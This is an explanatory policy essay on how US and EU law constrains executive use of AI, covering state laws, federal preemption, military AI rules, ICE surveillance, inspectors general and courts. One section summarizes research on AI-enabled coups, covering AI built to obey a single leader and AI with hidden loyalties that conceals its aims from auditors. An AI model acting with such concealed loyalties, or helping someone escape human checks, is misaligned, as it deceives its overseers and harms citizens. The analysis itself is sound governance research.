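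Trump's tone has also shifted. Giella reports that on December 4 he said of super intelligence, "We have to be a little bit careful with that." This shift did not require an election, so it can also reverse without one.

#### Europe's delays

The European Union's AI Act is a statute, which is much harder to make than an accord. It took effect in stages from August 2024. The rules for "high-risk" uses, such as AI that screens job applicants or helps decide who gets welfare benefits, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, arguing that the technical standards companies needed weren't ready. In 2026 Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the rules.

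Ursula von der Leyen led both the Commission that proposed the Act in 2021 and the one that proposed the delay. Companies, the US government and several other governments had lobbied for more time. The delay did not affect other parts of the Act, including its bans on certain uses and its duties for developers of general-purpose models, which had applied since 2025. It applied to rules that nobody had started to follow, much like the provisions of the Affordable Care Act that never took effect. These rules include duties on public authorities that use AI in policing, migration and welfare, so the delay postponed some of the most useful protections for a citizen worried about government misuse.

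The three-term calculation did not include reversals like these. If a government that stays in office, or a successor from the same party, also abandons a commitment with probability 0.1 per term, the order's chance of surviving three terms falls from 34 to 27 percent, and the more durable commitment's chance falls from 86 to 73 percent.

### State laws as a backstop

Without a comprehensive federal AI law, American states have written their own. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects whistleblowers at these companies, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which Alex Bores co-wrote, takes effect on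 January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law.

A developer usually writes one safety plan for the whole country, so a single large state can keep a requirement in effect nationwide. Suppose each of the two laws has a 70 percent chance of lasting three terms, independently of the other. The chance that at least one lasts is then 1 − 0.3², or 91 percent. But Congress could override both at once, and a 20 percent chance of that would lower the figure to about 73 percent.

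States can also delay AI commitments without a change of governor. Colorado passed a broad law against discrimination by AI systems in 2024, and in 2025 Governor Jared Polis signed a postponement of its start date from February to June 2026. The law was also at the center of a court fight, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* (October 2026).

A more basic limit on state laws as a defense against executive misuse of AI is that states generally can't regulate federal agencies. California can't tell the federal tax agency how to choose people for audits, even though it can make a company disclose its safety plans. A state can still restrict its own police and refuse to share its own data, as Illinois tried to do with license plate records.

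### Federal attempts to override the states

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a large budget bill. The Senate removed the ban that July by a vote of 99 to 1. Republican leaders' second attempt, through the annual defense bill that autumn, also failed.

Trump then turned to an executive order in December 2025, telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws his administration considered too burdensome, and asked federal agencies to look for ways to override those laws.

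An order can direct federal officials, but only the Constitution, an act of Congress, a treaty, or an agency rule authorized by Congress can override a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC, a Washington privacy group, has contested every federal move toward preemption since that order on those grounds. The 2019 net neutrality ruling helps EPIC's argument, since an agency without power to regulate AI would have trouble stopping states from doing so. The threats may still work without a win in court. A state legislator might drop a bill to protect a broadband grant, although that wouldn't count as preemption.

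The most serious proposal in Congress is the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft released on June 4, 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. It would also require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the draft would write existing federal AI programs into law, which would make them harder for a later president to abolish.

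House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labor unions and consumer advocates opposed it. A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the suspension as covering laws related to AI *development*. California's and New York's laws on powerful models would therefore be the obvious targets, while a state law on police use of facial recognition would presumably survive.

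Supporters of the bargain can argue that a statutory federal audit requirement would bind every major developer, and that only another act of Congress could repeal it. Opponents can reply that federal officials would have to enforce the audits, and a president could neglect them while the state laws were suspended. A better version would let states enforce the federal standard or restore their laws if the audits stopped.

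As of early December 2026, Congress has not broadly preempted state AI laws. Democrats take control of both houses in January, but Trump can veto their bills. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard is possible. California's law is in force and New York's takes effect in a few weeks, though the Justice Department's task force can still challenge either in court.

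## How AI could reduce an executive's need for cooperation

States generally can't regulate federal agencies, and voters may never learn what an agency has done. Between elections, the most immediate restraint on an executive is often its own staff. In September 1972 John Dean, a lawyer for President Richard Nixon, gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the federal tax agency, a list of about 490 staff and supporters of Nixon's election opponent, George McGovern, and asked him to investigate them. Walters consulted the treasury secretary, who told him to do nothing. Walters locked the list in a safe. Voters knew nothing about the request when they re-elected Nixon in a landslide that November.

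Carrying out an illegal order usually takes many people, and any of them can refuse, delay or leak. Suppose it takes 20 officials, each with a 5 percent chance of refusing or going to the press. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. If software takes over most of the work and only three officials remain, the chance falls to 14 percent.

A single refusal doesn't always stop an order. In October 1973 Nixon's attorney general and his deputy both left office rather than fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal, and the next official in line fired him the same evening. But their departure made the public aware of what had happened, and the House soon began an impeachment inquiry. Officials also often comply, as Australia's civil servants did when they ran Robodebt for more than four years. Refusal seems most likely when an order is flagrantly wrong, as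 it was for the South Korean soldiers who held back in December 2024.

### Three ways AI could weaken this restraint

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove an executive's need for cooperation. Even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, and this dependence spreads power through society. AI systems could do the same jobs without needing to be persuaded. The argument concerns AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as strategy, hacking and public administration, and robots that can replace soldiers. In April 2025, Davidson and his colleagues noted that many researchers and industry leaders thought such systems could plausibly arrive within five or ten years. They name three risk factors.

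**AI loyal to one leader.** A leader has to earn and keep the loyalty of human staff, but developers could build AI systems that simply obey the leader. Forethought doesn't expect this by default, because many people would insist that government systems follow the law. But a head of state has legitimate authority over the executive branch, so a demand for obedient systems can sound reasonable. It is also hard for designers to decide what a system should do when a president and a court disagree about what is legal, and they would have less time to decide in a war or other emergency.

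**Hidden loyalties.** An AI system could appear to serve the agency that bought it while secretly serving someone else, most likely a senior figure at the company that made it. Researchers have already trained models to conceal their aims, although Forethought judged in 2025 that this kind of deception was still basic and easy to discover. It could become harder to detect if a company's AI is much more capable than the tools its auditors use. Elected leaders could exploit hidden loyalties or be harmed by them.

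**Exclusive access to capabilities.** A few officials or company leaders could have far better AI advice than anyone trying to check them, because the most capable systems are expensive to develop and companies may keep dangerous abilities from the public. If everyone had equally good AI, legislators, judges and journalists could use it to keep up with the executive. Exclusive access doesn't depend on robots or on replacing civil servants, so it could matter earlier than the other factors.

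Most of this applies to authoritarian drift as well as to sudden coups. In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says that elected leaders who dismantle checks on their power need justifications that a broad coalition can support. With enough obedient AI, a leader could manage with a smaller coalition and weaker justifications. Strikes would also be much less effective if AI could do the strikers' jobs, and the leader could eventually replace even close allies with AI.

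### How likely Davidson thinks it is

Davidson told AXRP that the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States was 10 percent, a number he called "very made up." He thinks it fairly likely that a small number of companies will control the most capable AI and that their leaders will use it to gain some extra influence. He is less sure that someone would then take an egregious step, or that the attempt would work. He suggested roughly 40 percent for each of two such uncertain steps, which multiplies to 16 percent. While explaining this, he wondered whether 10 percent was too low, because the attempt could come from either a company or the government.

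The estimate depends heavily on those two guesses. Putting each step at 20 percent gives an overall estimate of 4 percent, while putting each at 60 percent gives 36 percent. Because there is no record of similar events to help choose between these guesses, the calculation is more useful for finding where people disagree than for settling the disagreement.

### Objections

Leaders already get obedience by appointing loyalists, and Turkey's government removed thousands of judges without AI. But loyalists are limited in number, often lack the skills of the people they replace, and can change their minds or talk to reporters. Software can be copied, so a shortage of willing and competent staff would no longer slow a purge.

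Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, raised several other objections in the interview, including that opponents would have AI too. Davidson replied that the executive controls the government's own systems, so opponents couldn't put their AI in charge of those systems. Their AI could analyze a decision to cut off someone's benefits, for example, but it would have no legal authority to reverse it. This reply is convincing for work the government has fully automated. But where human officials still make the decisions, opponents' AI could help those officials recognize an illegal order and explain why they won't follow it.

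Filan also suggested that anyone able to give an AI system a hidden loyalty should worry that it has hidden goals of its own. Davidson thought a developer might have tests good enough to feel safe, and might already be selling the system widely despite some risk. But he agreed that leaders who took this danger seriously would hesitate.

Davidson thinks the technical obstacles could be decisive in some cases. A modern military uses hundreds of systems, its contractors check designs, and investigators might find a system's hidden loyalty years later. But these obstacles mostly apply to a company acting in secret. A president who openly asks for obedient systems, and claims the authority to have them, doesn't have to hide anything, so the main obstacles for an elected executive are legal and political.

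Another objection is that people sometimes do good by breaking the law. Filan's example is the founding of the United States, which was illegal under British law. Forethought's remedies include buying military systems from several suppliers and using AI that follows the law, but Davidson conceded that strict law-following could lock in too much. He also argued that no option is neutral, because once a government has automated its agencies and armed forces, someone has already decided whom they will obey in a constitutional crisis. Human staff make that decision only when the crisis comes, and thousands of them take part.

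### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best measurements of AI as a tool of political control come from China in the 2010s. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines records of local unrest with police purchases of facial recognition. According to ScienceBlog, the data cover 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019.

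Police bought more facial recognition after unrest. When a prefecture's unrest rose by one standard deviation, its purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher just before unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to protests more than preparing for them.

Measuring whether the technology worked was harder, because the places that bought the most also had the most unrest. Beraja and colleagues got around this by using the weather, which affects whether people gather but is outside police control. They compared how much weather suited to protest raised unrest in places with different amounts of police AI. One standard deviation more AI reduced the weather's effect by a quarter. The same increase in both AI and high-resolution cameras reduced it by half, while cameras without AI made no clear difference. AI bought by agencies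 other than the police also had no clear effect, which counts against the idea that better governance, rather than police AI, explains the results.

The figure of a quarter is uncertain, as the standard error in the main estimate implies a range from almost no effect to about half. The measure of unrest also relies on news reports, which Chinese censors influence, although the pattern was similar for protests, public demands and threats. Beraja and colleagues state that they are not claiming AI is the main source of China's political stability.

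The finding about police staffing is the most relevant to Forethought's argument. A year after a police department bought facial recognition, it was hiring significantly fewer officers, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. The government still needed people, but fewer of them and in different jobs. An officer may be more willing to pass on a name from a desk than to face a crowd on patrol, though the study didn't examine who refused orders.

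The purchases also helped the suppliers. Within two years of a first police contract issued after unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products (a 49 percent increase), some of them for commercial customers. Companies with such contracts were about three times as likely to begin exporting. A government that buys tools of control can therefore strengthen an industry with an interest in selling more of them, including to other governments.

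### Immigration enforcement and speech in the United States

In the United States, the most publicized of the disputed uses of AI involve immigration enforcement. Early in 2026, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) sent thousands of agents to Minnesota in Operation Metro Surge, which the city of Minneapolis estimated led to 4,000 arrests. Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026) report in *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* that agents used Mobile Fortify, a phone app that scans a person's face and searches for it in several government databases. They argue that the app turned immigration enforcement into a wider dragnet that reaches citizens as well as immigrants. DHS has defended the app as a lawful way to check identity and immigration status.

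Observers of immigration agents say that the government has also used its technology against them. Raw Story's *Trump DHS accused of scanning peaceful protesters' faces* (2026) reports that three of them sued DHS in July 2026. They say the department illegally recorded them and then revoked their membership of its trusted traveler programs, which speed up border checks. Court records from Maine make part of this more plausible. In *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*, Kimery (2026) reports that the records show how information held by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) can feed into border screening. That doesn't prove that officials used the information to punish anyone, which is for the courts to decide.

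ICE also monitors social media, and in 2025 it bought AI software for this from Zignal Labs, according to Schwenk's *ICE Just Spent Millions on a Social Media Surveillance AI Program* (2025). Wilkins's *ICE Deploying Tech to Monitor Social Media Constantly* (2026) describes documents in which the *Christian Science Monitor* and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley found that ICE later asked contractors for daily reports on "negative references to ICE." YAC News' *ICE sought real-time social media watch and daily logs of criticism* (2026) reports that the plan covered nine platforms and that ICE hired a contractor, Amivero, on an order worth up to $8.19 million.

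ICE's stated purpose is to find "potential threats and dangerous activities" that could disrupt its lawful work. A defender of the program could add that the posts are public and that any agency may look for threats against its staff. That would justify reports on threats, but a daily summary of criticism covers much more. It is also unclear from Wilkins's description of the documents how much of the reading AI does. Plaintiffs have sued, arguing that the monitoring violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. According to *ICE social media monitoring faces First Amendment lawsuit* (Krištopaitytė, 2026), an ICE document suggests that people can opt out by not posting.

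When critics of an agency stop posting, they make it harder for people to resist together, because others who share their view are less likely to find out how many people agree with them. In Cason and Mui's experiments, people resisted together far more often when they could tell each other that they intended to.

Border Patrol's use of financial data shows how technology can also change what cooperation involves. Cushing, a writer for Techdirt, relayed a September 2026 report by 404 Media about secretive "predictive policing" units. The units analyze Americans' financial activity and other data and pass the results to local police, who then stop drivers whom nobody suspects of a specific crime. An officer who gets such a tip may have no way to tell whether there is a good reason for it, and people can refuse an improper order only if they can recognize it as improper.

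None of these American cases is close to the future that Forethought describes. Operation Metro Surge needed thousands of agents, and monitoring social media still takes contractors and two ICE units. So far the technology has mainly let each person do more, such as identify a stranger on the street in moments. That lowers the number of people an abuse requires, though not to anywhere near zero.

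### What a hostile successor inherits

A government acting in good faith can also make later abuse easier. In *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, the political scientist Andrew Peterson observes that turning a traditional agency against political opponents requires persuading many officials to bend the rules in the same direction. Some will refuse or leak, and officials' explanations may not match. An agency that uses AI for its reviews has a more uniform process, so a successor depends less on particular people.

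In Peterson's model, a government first inherits a set of safeguards, then decides how much AI to use, and finally hands the system to a successor who may be an autocrat. An autocratic successor looks for harmful actions in the gray area of the law that will still pass the agency's review. Two features of the system affect the chance of finding one:

- **Scale, x**, is the share of official decisions that go through AI-assisted review, from 0 to 1.
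- **Standardization, s**, is how uniform and repeatable those reviews are, also from 0 to 1.

Vulnerability, p, is the chance that an autocratic successor finds at least one harmful action that passes review and lasts long enough to matter. With simplified symbols, the formula is:

p = 1 − exp(−(m + hxs))

Here m is the vulnerability that would exist without any standardized AI system, and h is how much scale and standardization add to it. Because x and s multiply each other, a large system with inconsistent reviews is less exposed than a large system with uniform ones. With the invented values m = 0.05 and h = 0.5, the results are:

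| Scale x | Standardization s | Vulnerability p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 14 percent |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 22 percent |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 21 percent |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 34 percent |

Raising scale alone adds about 8 points and raising standardization alone adds about 7, but raising both adds 20. Governments will often raise both, because an agency that sends more cases through AI can't have people examine every doubtful one and therefore needs more uniform rules. These figures assume that an autocrat has already taken office. If the chance of that were 10 percent, raising both would increase the overall risk from 1.4 to 3.4 percent.

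Clear rules and records also make openly illegal acts easier to detect, a benefit of standardization that p leaves out. Suppose scale is 0.8, and raising standardization from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the chance that open abuse succeeds from 40 to 15 percent. The chance that an autocrat succeeds, either through open abuse or within the rules, falls from 45 to 34 percent. Raising standardization again, to 0.9, might cut the chance of successful open abuse only to 10 percent. The combined chance then rises to 40 percent, because the system has become easier to exploit within the rules.

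*AI Governance under Political Turnover* doesn't conclude that agencies should keep worse records. Records that let outsiders review decisions reduce the risk, while uniform approval criteria that insiders can learn and reuse increase it. The model has three safeguards that are meant to preserve the first without the second:

1. *Limits on access.* Separate duties and access controls restrict how many proposals political leaders can put through review.
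2. *Separation of review from operations.* The office that judges whether an action is acceptable is independent of the one that carries it out, so leaders can't easily turn its feedback into a plan.
3. *Fast appeals and remedies.* People can challenge a harmful action and have it reversed before it does lasting damage.

If safeguards halved h in the last row of the table, vulnerability would drop from 34 to 21 percent. But a government can buy AI much faster than it can set up an independent office or speed up the courts. The model also implies that systems adopted in a crisis will outlast it, since later governments will find it too expensive to rebuild them completely.

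Peterson considers the objection that clearer rules could shrink the gray area and leave a hostile successor less to exploit. If they shrink it fast enough, more standardization need not become harmful. Which effect is stronger probably varies by agency. A rule setting the income limit for a benefit can cover nearly every case, but deciding which organizations pose a security threat will always require judgment.

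The model's predictions are testable but have not been tested against data. After a change of government, contested actions that still pass official review should be more common in agencies with larger and more standardized AI systems. The difference should be smaller where AI only advises or where an independent office reviews the actions. The yearly inventories of federal AI systems could help researchers measure scale in American agencies, if Congress extends the law that requires them.

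## Legal limits on the executive's use of AI

The safeguards in Peterson's model would need the force of law. A law restrains an executive only if people can detect breaches and act on them, and in the United States many of the people responsible for this work for the president.

### Military AI in the 2027 defense bill

Congress often makes AI policy through its annual defense bill. LawAI, a legal research institute, lists among the provisions of the 2026 law a committee of senior Pentagon officials to prepare for advanced AI. For the 2027 bill, the Senate Armed Services Committee in June 2026 approved rules on military AI and autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the main requirements:

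- **Human judgment.** Personnel must exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment," and commanders and operators must keep ultimate responsibility for the use of force.
- **Means of intervention.** Operators must be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control.
- **Records.** Systems must keep the data and logic behind their choice of targets.
- **Incident data.** The Pentagon must collect reports of failures, unintended behavior and near misses in one place.
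- **Nuclear weapons.** AI may not make any decision to launch or detonate one.

The phrase about human judgment comes from Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy that has never clearly defined "appropriate." Putting the phrase in a statute would still matter, because a defense secretary can rewrite a directive. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that on June 5, Trump told the Pentagon to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI and to update the directive within 90 days. They also report that the Senate text would stop the Pentagon from removing people from decisions to kill.

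These rules would do more to prevent accidents than to prevent abuse. A commander who orders an unlawful strike is still exercising human judgment, and the nuclear ban does not limit the president's sole authority to order a launch. The record-keeping rule is more useful against misuse because records could show who chose a target and why. During the war with Iran, a missile hit a school and killed 175 people, mostly young girls. The technology scholar Kevin Baker blamed a targeting system called Maven, which he said relied on information from when the site was part of a military compound. Good records would help investigators distinguish that kind of failure from a deliberate choice.

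Operators and Pentagon staff would usually be the first to notice a breach. The committee assigned the Pentagon's testing office to check whether systems work as expected, but the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. Congress could respond to a breach by holding hearings or cutting funding, but judges rarely hear challenges to military operations. A president could also sign the bill and then announce a narrow reading of it. George W. Bush did this in 2005 with a ban on cruel treatment of prisoners, citing his powers as commander in chief.

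### The rival bills

The committee text largely follows a bill by two Democratic senators, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and takes substantial parts from another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Senators Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin, also Democrats, have separate proposals. Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* is more demanding than the committee text in several ways:

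| Issue | Committee text | Schiff's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers for an attack | Commanders and operators | One designated commander for each engagement or class of engagements, however much AI contributed |
| Stopping a system | Operators must be able to intervene | The system must also break off by itself if it can't stay within its set time, area and targets |
| Records | Data and logic behind target selection | The same, plus what the human operators did |
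| Review | Writes the Pentagon's existing process into law | Three senior officials must jointly check the design before formal development begins |

Schiff's bill also ties military AI to the Pentagon's ethical principles as they stood on January 1, 2025, so a later defense secretary could not loosen the legal standard by rewriting the principles.

The bills differ most on domestic surveillance, where the Arms Control Association found the committee text less specific than the other Democratic senators' proposals. Slotkin's bill would ban the Pentagon from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans. The committee text requires autonomous weapons and military AI to comply with existing law and policy, which adds little protection where the law already permits such surveillance.

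Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed banning AI from nuclear targeting as well as launch decisions, but the committee left her proposal out. House members want limits on autonomous weapons to also cover mission planning and target selection, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. Those limits would apply to systems like Israel's Lavender, which leaves the attack to soldiers.

### Where the defense bill stands

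As of December 5, 2026, none of these rules is law. The Senate committee voted 18 to 9 to send its bill to the full Senate. Legislators face issue bundling, as voters do. Kelly voted against the bill even though it contained his own AI provision, because of its $1.15 trillion cost and Trump's decision to go to war with Iran in defiance of Congress.

On July 14 the Senate voted 50 to 46 to take up the bill (LegiScan, *US SB4784*, 2026), short of the 60 votes needed. CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026) says the vote failed because Democrats opposed Trump's handling of the war. Eight days later the House passed its own version 216 to 212, and its Republican leaders planned to attach a bill with stricter voter identification rules (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026). In October, Center for American Progress'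 *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) urged Congress to include strong AI limits in the final text.

The bill may now pass as part of a larger package. On December 3, Senate Majority Leader John Thune took a procedural step toward combining it with a stopgap spending bill, which Congress needs by December 11 to avoid a government shutdown. Rosenberg and Rainey (2026), in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*, report that Thune thinks negotiators could release a text this weekend. The negotiators could still change or drop the AI rules. If the package fails, the bill will expire with this Congress in early January, and the new Democratic majorities will have to start again.

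### When agencies buy personal data

The Fourth Amendment usually requires police to get a warrant before searching someone's property or private records. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court applied this requirement to phone companies' records of a customer's location over a week or more. But agencies can buy similar information from data brokers, who gather it from phone apps, and government lawyers have argued that a purchase isn't a search. AI can link the millions of phones in these databases to homes, workplaces and protests.

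The proposed Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would bar police and intelligence agencies from buying data from brokers if they would otherwise need a court order to get it. The House passed it 219 to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. The bill would keep illegally bought data out of court, which would protect defendants but do little for people the government never prosecutes, such as the observers of immigration agents who say they lost their trusted traveler membership.

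The Privacy Act of 1974 generally bars federal agencies from keeping records of how Americans use their First Amendment rights, and it lets people sue. It makes an exception for authorized law enforcement, and ICE justifies its social media monitoring on roughly that basis. A judge would have to decide whether a daily report on criticism fits the exception.

Outsiders often learn about data purchases from contracts, but contracts don't show what officials did with the data. In 2023 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that ICE and two other agencies had bought phone location data without completing the required privacy assessments. One official had told a colleague about using such data to track coworkers. ICE said it had stopped using the data, but by late 2025 it had bought a similar tool, according to 404 Media.

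### Withholding money

Congress can forbid an agency to spend money on a particular use of AI, or withhold funds until the agency does something. The Senate defense bill often uses the second method. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes limits on officials' travel until they meet set objectives. One section of *Senate Bill 4784* (Bill Sponsor, 2026) restricts the Air Force secretary's travel funds until a briefing on a laboratory project takes place. Congress could use the same method to make an agency hand over its AI logs.

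Congress could also impose larger restrictions. Rosenberg and Rainey report that Senate Republicans are becoming more open to a Democratic proposal that could block money for offensive operations against Iran. Auditors can often detect breaches of such funding limits because spending leaves records, and Congress can retaliate in the next budget.

If Congress refuses funding, a determined executive can look for money elsewhere. In the 1980s Congress cut off military aid to the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. Ronald Reagan's staff secretly kept them supplied, partly with the proceeds of arms sales to Iran. Prosecutors won several convictions, but courts overturned two of the most important, and President George H. W. Bush pardoned six other people.

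Funding limits may also work less well against AI than against armies. Soldiers need pay every month, while an agency that already owns the software and data may need little new money to misuse them. A ban on spending should therefore cover staff time and computing as well as new purchases.

### Inspectors general

An inspector general works inside an agency, investigates it and reports to its head and Congress. Inspectors can demand internal documents and often see classified systems, so they are better placed than almost anyone to find misuse of AI. But they can't order an agency to stop it. The heads of some departments, including Defense, can also block an inspector's investigation to protect national security, although they have to tell Congress.

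The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general. Trump fired about 17 of them in January 2025 without doing so. A federal judge ruled the firings unlawful that September but declined to reinstate the inspectors, partly because Trump could give notice and fire them again.

Tax law shows how an inspector general can support a criminal ban. Since 1998 it has been a crime for the president, the vice president or their staff to ask the tax agency to audit a particular taxpayer. Any tax official who receives such a request must report it to an inspector general. When John Dean brought the agency his list of McGovern supporters, the official who received it locked it in a safe. Today that official would also have to report it.

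The ban covers only requests about a *particular* taxpayer, which leaves a gap that matters for AI. A White House aide could ask for a new risk model that gives extra weight to donations to certain kinds of charity. Prosecutors might argue that this was an indirect request to audit particular people, but they would have a harder case, and they work for the president. Congress could close the gap by forbidding White House staff to request changes to audit models and requiring the tax agency to report every change to the inspector.

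### Getting the logs to Congress

No general law gives Congress regular access to the logs of federal AI systems. Committees can ask for them and, if an agency refuses, issue a subpoena. From January, Democrats will control those committees. But the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute an official who defies a subpoena, and a civil lawsuit to enforce one can outlast a presidency. The House subpoenaed Don McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019, but he did not testify until June 2021, after Trump had left office.

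When the president's party controls Congress, the opposition usually can't issue subpoenas. A 1928 law lets any seven members of the House oversight committee, or five of its Senate counterpart, request information from agencies, but the Supreme Court has never settled whether members can enforce these requests in court.

A statute could require agencies to deliver logs on a fixed schedule, so that a missed delivery would be a warning. The logs would need to show who ran each search, what they asked for and which version of the model answered. Agencies should promptly send copies outside the executive, because an official who controls the only copy can delete it.

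AI could search the logs for unusual patterns, such as a burst of queries about one party's donors, so legislators would not have to read millions of entries themselves. But the logs would contain a great deal of private information, which legislators could also misuse. A small professional staff could do the first search and show legislators only the entries they need.

### Going to court

Unlike inspectors and congressional committees, courts can order an executive to stop, but somebody has to sue first. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged surveillance under Section 702. The Supreme Court dismissed their case 5–4 because they couldn't show that the government was intercepting their messages or was about to. This makes secret surveillance hard to challenge, and a taxpayer who doesn't know that a model picked them for an audit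 has the same problem.

In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, a system that combined personal data to flag possible welfare fraud. Dutch law allowed civil rights groups to sue in the public interest, without showing that the system had flagged any of their members. The court ruled that SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because outsiders couldn't check how it worked.

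American judges would still need records to examine. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) counts more than 3,600 uses of AI in federal agencies, 445 of which the agencies call high-impact, and proposes three changes to the law. Agencies would keep a dossier on each system that records its purpose, its tests, how it is monitored and every version. They would have to go through a formal process when updating a model effectively changed the rule the model applies. Judges would defer to agencies that had audited their AI against set standards, rather than deferring to agency expertise.

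The second change directly addresses the quiet adjustment of an audit threshold. Defenders of agencies might object that developers update models constantly, so requiring a process for each important update would slow useful improvements. Caputo answers the general concern about burden by arguing that an agency can reuse one evaluation across many decisions. The proposal to reward audits has a different weakness, because an agency might pass an audit of accuracy and fairness and still use the system for an improper purpose.

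If an executive ignores a court order, judges can hold officials in contempt and fine or jail them. But the marshals who would enforce those penalties work for the Justice Department. Courts therefore depend on officials' willingness to obey and on the political consequences of open defiance.

### What *Trump v. Slaughter* means for an AI regulator

Congress used to protect some regulators from political pressure by letting the president remove them only for misconduct or neglect. The Supreme Court approved this in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935 and ended it for most agencies on June 29, 2026. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, it ruled 6–3 that Trump had lawfully fired Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, without cause (Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026)). Chief Justice John Roberts wrote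 that the commission "unquestionably exercises executive power" (quoted in Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026)). On that reasoning, the president must be able to control the commission.

The Federal Reserve, which sets interest rates, is an exception. On the same day as the Slaughter ruling, the Court upheld the Fed's independence in *Trump v. Cook*, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026). Trump had tried to remove Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, over alleged false statements on mortgage agreements, according to Paul Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey’s Executor but Preserves the Fed’s Independence*.

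A new AI commission would probably not qualify for the same exception. In a 2025 order, the Court called the Federal Reserve "uniquely structured" and cited its roots in the country's first national banks. A commission that could fine AI companies or stop them from training models would look much more like the Federal Trade Commission. Reserving some seats for the opposition party wouldn't help much if the president could fire whoever held them. Justice Elena Kagan warned in 2025 that such removals might "extinguish the agencies' bipartisanship and independence," according to the BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*.

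A democratic argument for the ruling is that, as Caputo points out, it makes responsibility easier to assign. Voters who dislike what a regulator does can blame the president, who can no longer claim to have lacked control. But voters can blame the president only for actions they hear about, and the same administration has made it easier to fire some career officials who might otherwise have told them.

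Congress could still assign some oversight of the executive's AI to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress and whose head the president can't fire. The GAO could test models, store agencies' logs and publish its findings. It couldn't give companies orders, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that Congress can't give executive powers to an official it can remove, such as the GAO's head. Those orders would have to come from the executive, a court or a state.

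### The power to stop a training run

A government with the power to stop a company from building a dangerous model could also use that power to punish a company it dislikes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who opposes a general pause, proposed legislation for the leading AI developers. The legislation would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

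David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture," according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself, for example by supporting expensive requirements that keep out smaller competitors. The suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic would help shape rules for its rivals and can afford testing that a startup can't. But rules that applied only to the largest training runs would mostly burden Anthropic and its biggest competitors. Whether the plan would amount to capture depends heavily on where Congress set the size threshold and who could change it.

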